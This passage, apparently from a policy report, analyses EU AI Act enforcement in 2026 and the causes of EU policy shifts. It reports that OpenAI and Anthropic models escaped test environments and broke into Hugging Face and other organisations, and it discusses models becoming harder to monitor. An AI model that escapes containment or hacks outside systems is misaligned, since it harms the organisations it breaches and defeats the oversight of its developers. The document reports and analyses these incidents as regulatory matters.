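The Commission used the first of these powers within a month of receiving them. On 1 September 2026 it confirmed that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to an AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). It did not name them, but Henna Virkkunen later said that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

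Published accounts disagree about the date of the AI Office's first requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who was close to the events because his firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The wrong date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests that weekend.

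Sources also differ on the number of requests. Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about twenty received questions on copyright and training data. Mondaq and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) report more than 30 requests on copyright alone. Virkkunen's figures are more likely to be correct, because she is the responsible commissioner and they roughly add up to the total the Commission confirmed.

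In the safety requests, the Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems. It also asked what access outside evaluators receive, what developers do with their recommendations, and how developers monitor use after release. The Commission included guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) links the requests to incidents in which models had broken out of their test environments.

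According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Some of these companies may have had no contact with the office, their European supervisor, before receiving a formal letter.

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the separate rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, but Article 91 has no such exception for model providers, which "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach, and in October it was reviewing the replies.

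### The people behind the powers

At the end of July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. The safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports 36 in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. By either count, fewer than 40 people must judge the safety work of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and every other developer of such models. Each developer knows far more about its own models than any outsider does.

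The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the new enforcement tasks. According to Soares, these still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, although McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, presents them as a new team that the EU had already rolled out. If all 38 joined the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people in total. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise GPAI models alone. In May, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

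Besides money, the AI Office needs access to the models and a secure place to test them. In the months before August, the office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. Since August, the office has had the legal power to require access. The Commission is building its own secure environments for the tests. Virkkunen has said that the models are becoming harder to evaluate and that the work takes expertise and time.

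A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and the national authorities, and first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which can lead to the model being evaluated or designated as one with systemic risk. It can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, became the office's lead scientific adviser. The experts can improve the office's judgement, but they cannot replace permanent staff who read model reports and follow up on answers.

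A new reporting tool lets people who work with AI providers confidentially tell the office about possible breaches. This could help a small supervisor more than several extra staff would, since an employee may know about a failed safety test that isn't in any document.

National authorities are a separate weak point. Member states were supposed to name them by August 2025, but a year later the Commission was still saying that effective enforcement would depend on governments designating them properly and giving them enough resources. Delays do little to weaken supervision of frontier models, because the Commission is responsible for it. They matter more for the businesses that build on those models. For example, a bank's chatbot may go unsupervised even while the AI Office is examining the underlying model.

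### Dialogue or early penalties

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says this approach would not change in August. The AI Office had already held such dialogues with developers for a year and planned to continue or intensify them. It would use its formal powers where dialogue was not sufficient.

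Researchers and civil-society groups asked for firmer enforcement. In an open letter before enforcement began, they told the Commission that the system's credibility depended on using penalties "in appropriate circumstances". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, and to act on dangers such as biological weapons without waiting for an accident.

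Christoph cites the Digital Services Act as a useful precedent. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened formal proceedings against X. In the first year it fined none of the platforms it investigated early, but Christoph argues that companies began to take the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. The comparison supports early formal action more than early fines. It is imperfect because the team enforcing that law was larger and could draw on years of experience with competition cases.

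Caution about fines is reasonable because a case has to hold up in court, and preparing one would occupy some of the few dozen people who are supposed to be evaluating models. Dialogue can also produce a safety improvement sooner than a contested penalty. But dialogue is private. If a developer promises the AI Office better security, outsiders cannot tell whether it kept the promise, and other developers do not learn what the office will accept.

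The August requests fall between the two positions. The Commission sent them three weeks after its powers began, sooner than its talk of continuity suggested. Virkkunen said they did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. Cooperation can therefore spare a developer a formal request. This gives companies a reason to talk to the office, but it also makes it important that the office can check what they say.

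## Whether EU law reaches models still in testing

The first big dispute over the Commission's new powers concerns models' behaviour during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had hacked three other organisations during testing. The AI Act mainly binds companies that put models on the EU market, and it exempts research and testing before a model is placed on the market. Whether the Commission can act against either company therefore depends on how far the exemption goes.

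### What the Commission has done so far

Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official left open whether a more formal step would follow. Members of the European Parliament got no advance notice. Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

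OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received safety questions from the European Commission in August. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Five days later, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

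The date of the questions about the incidents themselves is less certain. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also puts them in October. But Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that "specific questions" had gone to the two companies the previous Friday (6 November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). The October reports may partly describe the August letters, since the topics Virkkunen listed that month were the same. The companies had answered the August letters by the time she spoke in Lisbon.

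According to DN, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, but might delay the decision until January. The Commission had not announced any proceedings by 6 December. That day, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

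### What the Act covers before a release

A provider's duties for a GPAI model begin when it places the model on the EU market. The Act has a second trigger for AI systems, "putting into service", which includes a developer supplying a system for its own use in the EU, but it has no equivalent trigger for models.

Article 2 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) contains two research exemptions. Article 2(6) covers models and systems developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", which is little help to a company building a product to sell. Article 2(8) is much more useful to OpenAI and Anthropic because it covers "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market. According to the preamble (at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the legislators wanted to support innovation and respect freedom of science,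 and the exemption extends to "product-oriented" testing. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, part of its public guidance, also says that research and development before a release is not subject to the Act.

Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data and check that the system complies with the Act. A laboratory test in which a model breaks into another company's servers does not fit that definition, so the argument that a laboratory test becomes a real-world test once the model reaches the internet is weak.

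The Commission's best textual argument is that Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as its release and use. The Code of Practice, which both companies signed, goes further. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that signatories commit to managing risk "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release, and to continuing development only if they judge the risk acceptable. The duty to notify the Commission of a model that will cross the computing threshold also implies some contact before release.

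Article 55 can be reconciled with the exemption if a company may train and test a model without supervision but, once it releases the model in the EU, must be able to show that it also dealt with the risks of the earlier period. A defence lawyer could answer that developers keep training their models after release, so the word "development" still has a meaning even if it doesn't cover earlier tests. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) had noted the problem in April 2025, well before the incidents, listing the Act's relevance during development and the limits of the research exemption among the unclear points.

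### Does an escape bring a model under the Act?

A Commission official, giving the institution's view anonymously, told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post about the Euronews report. But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example. The company operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

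Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He said its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service.

Scannell's argument is stronger on this point. The Act applies when a company places a model on the market, and a company that loses control of a model has not supplied it to anyone, even if the model then affects the market. The comparison with a virus is a good reason to regulate AI laboratories, but governments that worry about escaping viruses write containment rules for laboratories, and the EU chose not to do that for AI research.

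The people who spoke to Bloomberg also said there could be a case against the companies for failing to assess risk properly during internal research. This argument rests on Article 55 and doesn't require treating an escape as a release. It would be strongest for a model that the company had placed on the EU market before the incident or placed there afterward. The Commission has asked which models were involved, and the answer may therefore matter more than how the escapes happened.

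### Three cases

The lawyers read the Act as covering only models on the EU market, while the official reads it as also covering a model that escapes from a test and affects that market.

Suppose that a Californian developer is testing a model it has never offered to anyone, and the model breaks into a software company in Lyon and deletes customer records. Under the lawyers' reading, the Act does not apply. The model also falls outside the legal definition of a GPAI model, which excludes models used for research before release. The French firm could still sue for damages, and the authorities could use other laws, since Article 2(8) requires research to comply with the rest of EU law. But hacking laws usually target deliberate break-ins, so they fit a testing accident poorly.

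Under the official's reading, the Act applies once the harm reaches Lyon, but it is less clear which duty the developer has broken. If the Act began to apply only when the model escaped, the developer had no duty under it to prevent the escape. The Commission could then examine only what the company did afterwards, such as how quickly it reported the incident and whether it fixed the cause. To punish poor containment, the Commission would have to argue that the duties apply during testing even though it does not enforce them then. The official's wording, "won't enforce", is consistent with that argument, but the Commission's public guidance contradicts it.

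**A released model misbehaves in a private test.** Suppose the developer has sold the model in Europe for three months and then tests it on a closed network, where it tries to attack a simulated bank. The Act applies on either reading, because Article 2(8) exempts only testing before release. The developer must take the result into account in its risk assessment, but it probably has no serious incident to report, since the attack did no harm outside the test.

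Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025, a model's life starts with its main training run, and the developer's later changes count as part of the same model. The Commission could use this to answer the company if it objected that it had tested a different model, such as one with the safeguards removed or with extra training. Developers often test variants of products they already sell. If OpenAI or Anthropic did so here, the research exemption would protect them much less than people have suggested in the public argument about "models in testing".

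**An unreleased model harms only firms outside the EU.** If the model in the first example had broken into a company in Melbourne with no European customers, the Act would not apply under either reading. That could change if the developer later released the model in Europe. The break-in would then be evidence of what the model can do, and the developer would have trouble defending a risk assessment that left it out.

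Most attacks on large online services would affect some people in the EU. An American cloud company usually has European customers, so under the official's reading an attack on its servers in Virginia could count as affecting the EU market. It may be less clear whether the breaches of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered did so. According to Bloomberg, the Commission asked both companies whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Under the Commission's own reading, the answer could decide whether it has a case.

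### Did the companies have to report the incidents?

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen's view that OpenAI and Anthropic were obliged to report the incidents to the AI Office and had done so. But the reporting duty has the same limits as the other duties in Article 55. If the models were unreleased and the lawyers are right, the companies reported the incidents voluntarily.

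Even for a released model, a break-in is not automatically a serious incident under the Act, which defines the term by results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Copying a few passwords might cause none of these. The Code fills part of the gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches. A cautious company would report the break-in anyway, because reporting takes little effort and not reporting could look like concealment.

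The larger problem is that a company can report only what it has noticed. Virkkunen said the Commission lacked a complete picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and found that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. She was referring to other companies as well as these two. According to Bot Mutiny, members of the scientific panel had warned in October that many incidents might go unreported.

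In November, an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, said that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Its signatories included the think tanks The Future Society and Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They also wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. Better checking would be useful under either reading of the Act, but the Commission can demand access to an unreleased model only if the Act covers it.

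### Models used only inside a laboratory

A company can also finish testing a model and have its own staff use it without selling it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for about six months before releasing it to the public. Staff may use such a model to write software, check security or help build its successor. A Californian law, SB 53, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but the AI Act has no such explicit rule.

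Under the lawyers' reading, a laboratory could use a model in this way indefinitely if it never placed the model on the market. The official's reading would change little day to day, since the Commission would have no role until something went wrong outside the company. It could then investigate the damage, but it would have missed the chance to examine the safeguards before the harm occurred.

In the memorandum for Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, Pistillo argues that the Act can apply before customers have access to a system. He argues that a developer puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU, and that the Act may also apply if people in the EU use the system's output. Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any deployment, "either internal or external". On this view, the exemption would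 end once employees began using the system for their work. The exemption for pure science would remain, but it does not cover a model that also answers emails or writes code for products, because science is not that model's "sole purpose".

This argument is more careful than the comparison with an escaped virus, but it has two problems. First, it requires a link to Europe, which exists when engineers in Dublin use an internal system but not when colleagues in San Francisco do, unless their output is used in the EU. Second, the safety duties in Article 55 apply to models, whereas "putting into service" applies to systems.

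The Act's preamble brings some internally used models within its scope. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service is treated as having placed the model on the market. Internal use counts only if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights, so a tool that summarises meetings would normally stay outside the Act. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products is more likely to count as essential, so the internal systems that matter most for safety are also the most likely to be covered.

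### Who would decide

The Commission decides this question first, when it chooses whether to open proceedings and on what legal basis. If it fined OpenAI or Anthropic or ordered changes, the company could challenge the decision before the General Court in Luxembourg and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Commission's broad reading could lead to its first legal clashes with the companies.

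OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue in court that a fine for the incidents they disclosed in July would be retroactive. Article 55 already applied by then, but the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that poor risk assessment or security continued after that date, which is another reason for it to ask how the companies changed their practices.

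A judgment on the scope of the exemption could take years. Parliament and the Council could clarify it sooner by amending the Act, as they did in less than eight months with the AI Omnibus. A settlement would be even quicker. OpenAI and Anthropic could offer the Commission binding commitments on how they contain models during tests. If the Commission accepted them, the companies would have new duties, but the scope of the exemption would remain undecided.

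## Why European AI policy tightens or loosens

Within two weeks in the summer of 2026, the EU fined Google €890 million, postponed its rules for high-risk AI and began enforcing those for frontier developers. Five forces could explain this mix of tightening and loosening: shocks that draw attention to a danger, pressure from industry and governments sympathetic to it, the difficulty of changing a law once it has passed, the readiness of technical standards, and foreign trade pressure. Any of these explanations can sound convincing once the outcome is known, so testing them requires predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

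### What each force predicts

A shock is a sudden event that puts a danger on the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely separately, and that policy changes when someone joins the three during a brief "window". Advocates therefore keep a proposal ready and wait for a problem they can attach it to. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines "focusing events". These are sudden, uncommon and harmful, and the public and officials learn about them at almost the same time. Birkland found that they change policy more in fields where organised groups are ready to use them.

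Industry pressure works because companies that would have to pay to comply with a rule know it would affect them and can hire lobbyists, while the people it protects, such as future job applicants, are scattered and mostly unaware of it. Governments often side with firms they hope will grow, as France, Germany and Italy did in 2023 when they opposed binding rules for foundation models.

Existing laws are hard to change. In "Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics" (2000), Paul Pierson argued that political choices become harder to reverse as people and organisations adapt to them. For instance, a company that has already hired a compliance team gains less from repeal than one that has not. EU procedure also makes change harder, because the old duties and dates remain in force until three institutions have acted.

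Standards and guidance turn legal phrases such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into tests that engineers can run. If the standards or guidance are late, companies have to guess how to comply, and even officials who support a rule may prefer to delay it.

Foreign trade pressure, finally, means threats of tariffs or other penalties from a government whose companies the rules affect. For European AI policy, that government is almost always the American one. (Washington can also restrict foreigners' access to American models, which is a different kind of leverage.)

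| Force | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks | Stricter rules on the danger exposed, soon after the event | A prominent scandal that changes neither law nor enforcement |
| Industry pressure | Relief from the rules that organised firms attack | A rule that survives a strong campaign to postpone it |
| Legislative inertia | Duties and dates hold unless a bill to change them is already under way | Quick changes to the law without such a bill |
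| Readiness of standards | Delay only where standards or guidance are late, and only until they arrive | Delay or relief that has nothing to do with missing guidance |
| Trade pressure | Relief for American firms after American threats | New action against American firms soon after a threat |

### The campaign to stop the clock

The campaign to postpone the AI Act peaked in the summer of 2025. In June, Poland suggested a pause to the other member states, and the Czech Republic asked for a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. That month Commissioner Virkkunen said the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidance were not ready in time, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which cited Politico.

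Until then, most of the lobbying had come from large American technology companies. Heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* notes that this changed on 3 July, when the heads of nearly fifty European companies and associations joined in. The companies included Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz, the chip-machine maker ASML, and two developers of AI models, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* describes their letter in detail. The signatories did not object to the Act's principles, but they called EU rules "unclear, overlapping, and increasingly complex" and asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the duties for GPAI models, due the following month, and the duties for high-risk AI, due in August 2026.

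Opponents of delay also lobbied, though with less money. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks business lobbying, accused the Commission of risking fundamental rights to benefit large technology companies. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who later helped lead its work on the Omnibus, thought some delay was acceptable but warned that the law would lose momentum if the delay was long.

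The day after the letter, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the idea, saying "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period". The GPAI duties began on schedule in August. In November the Commission did propose a delay, but only for high-risk AI, and the final Omnibus also left the GPAI rules unchanged.

Lobbying alone does not explain why only one set of rules changed. Companies had asked for changes to both, and the GPAI rules, which did not change, had the richer opponents. According to LB.ua, the Trump administration also urged the EU in April 2025 to abandon the Code of Practice, but the EU published it three months later.

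Missing standards predict the result better. The standards for high-risk AI were late, while developers of GPAI models had had the Code since July 2025. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union cites late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. The preamble alone is weak evidence, since legislators would be unlikely to write that they had given in to lobbyists. But Virkkunen had named late standards as a condition for a delay five months before the proposal, and the Commission's draft tied the start of the duties to when standards or guidance became available, as CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains. Officials who wanted only to relieve industry would have had little reason to include that link.

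Parliament and the Council then removed that link and fixed the start at the latest dates the draft had allowed, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they wanted to spare companies the uncertainty of a moving deadline. That aim is reasonable, but under a fixed date companies will have until December even if the standards are ready in early 2027, and missing standards cannot explain that extra time.

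The need for technical standards also cannot explain why the legislators weakened the duty to train staff in AI, because that duty needed none. The preamble justifies the change by citing the experience of "stakeholders" and the burden on smaller firms. In a European Parliament press release before the final vote, Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work with McNamara, told entrepreneurs that "we are reducing red tape". Industry pressure probably did not determine which rules the legislators postponed, but it seems to have increased the regulatory relief that came with the postponement.

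The lobbying explanation is harder to dismiss in a narrower form, in which governments protected their own firms. Most companies that gained from the high-risk delay are European, while most GPAI developers are American, so such protection would have produced the same split as missing standards. Mistral offers a partial test. It is French, it signed the July letter, and its government had opposed binding model rules in 2023, yet it got no postponement of the GPAI duties. But Mistral had also signed the Code by then, so keeping the date may have made little difference to it. The evidence favours missing standards but does not rule out protection of European industry.

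Inertia explains why the high-risk rules were delayed in 2026 but the GPAI duties were not delayed in 2025. When the company heads wrote in July 2025, the GPAI duties were less than a month away and no bill existed to change them. The Commission could not suspend the law on its own, and Regnier cited its legal obligation to keep the deadlines. The proposal to delay the high-risk rules came more than eight months before their deadline, and the legislators used nearly all of that time. CADE had warned in November that the original duties would take effect if the talks overran. Inertia does not explain why the legislators left GPAI enforcement alone in 2026, when they had a bill in front of them and could have moved that date too.

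### How the Grok images led to a ban

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave Grok an image-editing feature on X. Within days, users were asking Grok to undress real women and girls in photographs. The campaign group Centre for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexually explicit images in eleven days, including some 20,000 of children, according to Eunews. Under pressure, xAI limited the feature to paying subscribers and then blocked such edits wherever they were illegal. The Paris research group AI Forensics found that users could get around the block.

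The first official step came on 15 January 2026, when 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre right to the far left, called on the Commission to ban AI nudity apps under the AI Act (MLex, *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act*, 2026). On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act. The investigation covers whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it had sent the Commission a risk report before doing so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It needed no new law, so it could begin about a month after the scandal did.

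A ban on AI nudification apps required legislation. Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* describes lawmakers as divided over an explicit ban even as anger about Grok grew. The Council added a ban to its position at the last minute on 10 March. The next day the Commission confirmed that existing EU law did not prohibit AI systems capable of making non-consensual intimate deepfakes, and the main groups in Parliament agreed among themselves to include a ban, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. The full Parliament approved its negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45. Negotiators reached agreement in early May, and the Omnibus became law in July. The ban has applied since 2 December.

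Europe therefore had a signed law a little over six months after the scandal, and a ban in force about eleven months after it. The original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

The main reason for the speed was that legislators could write the ban into the Omnibus, a bill they were already negotiating and had to finish by 2 August. France and Spain had pushed for the ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole bill without it. A blocking minority in the Council needs at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. Those four have about 45%, so any government that wanted the postponement had to take the threat seriously.

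If the Commission had instead proposed a separate ban on the day it opened the X investigation, and the legislators had handled it as fast as the Omnibus, they would have signed it in mid-September. That estimate is optimistic, because the Commission needs time to draft a law and nothing would have forced the legislators to hurry. At the pace of the original AI Act, they would have finished in 2029. The Commission's review of which AI practices to prohibit was a regular route to new bans, but the Commission had missed the August 2025 deadline for it.

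These events fit Kingdon's account well. The problem arose suddenly, governments and members of Parliament had a simple solution, and the Omnibus gave them a window that would close in August. Including the ban in the Omnibus also helped the delay, because nobody could reject the delay in the final vote without rejecting the ban as well. The Greens faced this choice. Greens/EFA's *AI nudifier ban will protect women and children in EU* claims the ban as the group's own amendment and describes the rest of the Omnibus as deregulation.

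In summer 2026, AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Although this was also a shock, the EU had no suitable bill in progress. By early December, the Commission had sent both companies formal questions, but the EU had not changed the law. After the Grok images first spread, negotiators agreed on a ban within about the same length of time. The comparison is imperfect because images of abused children provoke a more immediate reaction than a computer intrusion, and a ban on them is easier to write.

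Even the nudification ban required careful drafting. Under the Omnibus, a company may not market a system intended to make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. It also may not market a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images if the system lacks reasonable safeguards, which include filters, training the model to refuse, and ways for the public to report misuse. The ban therefore does not cover every model that could produce a nude image. A user breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited images.

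A ban can take effect before governments are ready to enforce it. Just before the EU's ban on AI nudification tools began to apply, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). On the ban's first day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they do to keep nudification apps off their services (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

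The investigation of X was still undecided more than ten months after it began. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, doubts that Europe needed a new ban more than enforcement of its existing rules. X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok, and had classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Her criticism is persuasive for X, which already had a duty to assess such risks. It is weaker for a small nudification app with its own website, because the Digital Services Act's strictest duties apply only to very large services. Still, the shock affected legislation more than enforcement. Adding a paragraph to a bill already in progress took months, while the case against X, which can appeal, has taken longer.

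### Enforcement under threat of tariffs

On 21 July 2026, American lawmakers urged President Trump to investigate the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. Section 301 allows Washington to retaliate, including with tariffs, against foreign practices it judges unfair.

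Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. It found that Google had favoured its own services in search results and had stopped app developers from telling users about cheaper ways to pay. The Commission issued the fine even though the American government was preparing new tariffs to replace expiring ones (Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026)). European officials denied that the tariffs had affected the timing, according to Engadget's *Europe hits Google with $1 billion fine for boxing-out rivals*.

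Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". *Bruslju ni veliko mar za nove Trumpove grožnje*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reported that officials in Brussels were largely unmoved because they believed the previous year's trade agreement between Trump and Commission President von der Leyen had settled the tariff question. Bernd Lange, the German Social Democrat who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, said enforcement of European law must never depend on threats from Washington.

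The Commission continued, and within six weeks of the threat it had sent its first formal questions to GPAI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and had placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. A few weeks later the US State Department announced sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. The Commission still opened the Grok investigation into X in January 2026. In September the US government asked the EU's General Court for permission to support X's appeal against the fine, as Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine* reports.

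In these cases, American threats did not reliably stop European enforcement. The cases also make it hard to explain the AI Omnibus as a concession to Washington. The EU postponed rules that fall largely on European banks, employers and manufacturers, whereas a concession would have postponed the enforcement aimed at frontier developers.

The Commission's published decisions cannot show that the threats had no effect. If the Commission decides not to open a case, or quietly settles for a smaller fine, it doesn't publish the decision it would otherwise have taken. Counting only the cases that survived the pressure may therefore make the Commission look firmer than it is.

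According to Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times report, Trump's tariff threats influenced how the Commission handled cases against American companies over the previous 18 months and exposed internal disagreement about how firmly to apply the rules. One unnamed European official said that the Commission avoids needless provocation on technology. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied that geopolitical pressure keeps it from opening investigations.

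Both men could be right. Whelan's denial concerns the opening of investigations, and regulators could still avoid provocation by announcing a decision in a quieter week, choosing a gentler remedy or imposing a lower fine. The size of the Google penalty is weak evidence of such restraint. It was far below the $4.7 billion Android penalty, which Google had lost its last appeal against earlier that month, but the Android case concerned different conduct under a different law. The slow investigation of X is just as ambiguous, because large cases against companies with good lawyers are usually slow.

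In late November the US trade office was still preparing an inquiry into digital rules in the EU, South Korea and Australia, according to SBS's *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*, a South Korean account of a Politico report. So far the Commission has shown that it will act under the threat of this inquiry. Tariffs that reduced German carmakers' sales would be a harder test of that willingness, because member states would then have their own reason to ask for restraint.

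The Google fine is also limited evidence about frontier AI, since it concerned search results and an app store. The Commission also enforces the AI Act, but it has more experience with competition cases, and competition law is more settled. It might be less willing to risk a trade dispute over its first fine for poor model testing.

### Do these forces explain too much?

With five forces available, a careless analyst could explain anything. If policy tightens there has been a shock, if it loosens there has been lobbying, and if nothing happens there is inertia. The three decisions do exclude some explanations, however:

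- Industry pressure as the sole cause would have ruled out GPAI enforcement in August 2026, since companies had campaigned to postpone the model rules.
- Missing standards as the sole cause would have ruled out fixed dates and a weaker training duty.
- Inertia, if it were decisive, would have ruled out a change to the AI Act's main timetable within two years of its entry into force.
- Trade pressure, if it worked as a veto, would have ruled out the Grok investigation and the August letters to American developers.

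Shocks do best in these tests, but their test was also the easiest. Few events make a stronger case for a ban than a scandal about sexual images of children, and a weaker shock might have led only to a hearing. A fairer test would apply all five to decisions that nobody has taken yet.

The next deadline is December 2027, when the high-risk duties are due to start. If the standards are ready by then and the EU postpones the duties again, lobbying will explain the delay better than a lack of readiness. If the standards are late but the duties begin anyway because nobody proposed another amendment in time, inertia will have mattered most.

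The possible proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic are a weaker test of whether trade pressure influences the Commission than they seem. If the Commission opens them while Washington is preparing its inquiry, that will be further evidence that the US cannot block European enforcement. If it waits until January, as it was reportedly considering, outsiders will not be able to tell whether officials feared tariffs or were still reading the companies' answers.

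## American limits on model access and European technological sovereignty

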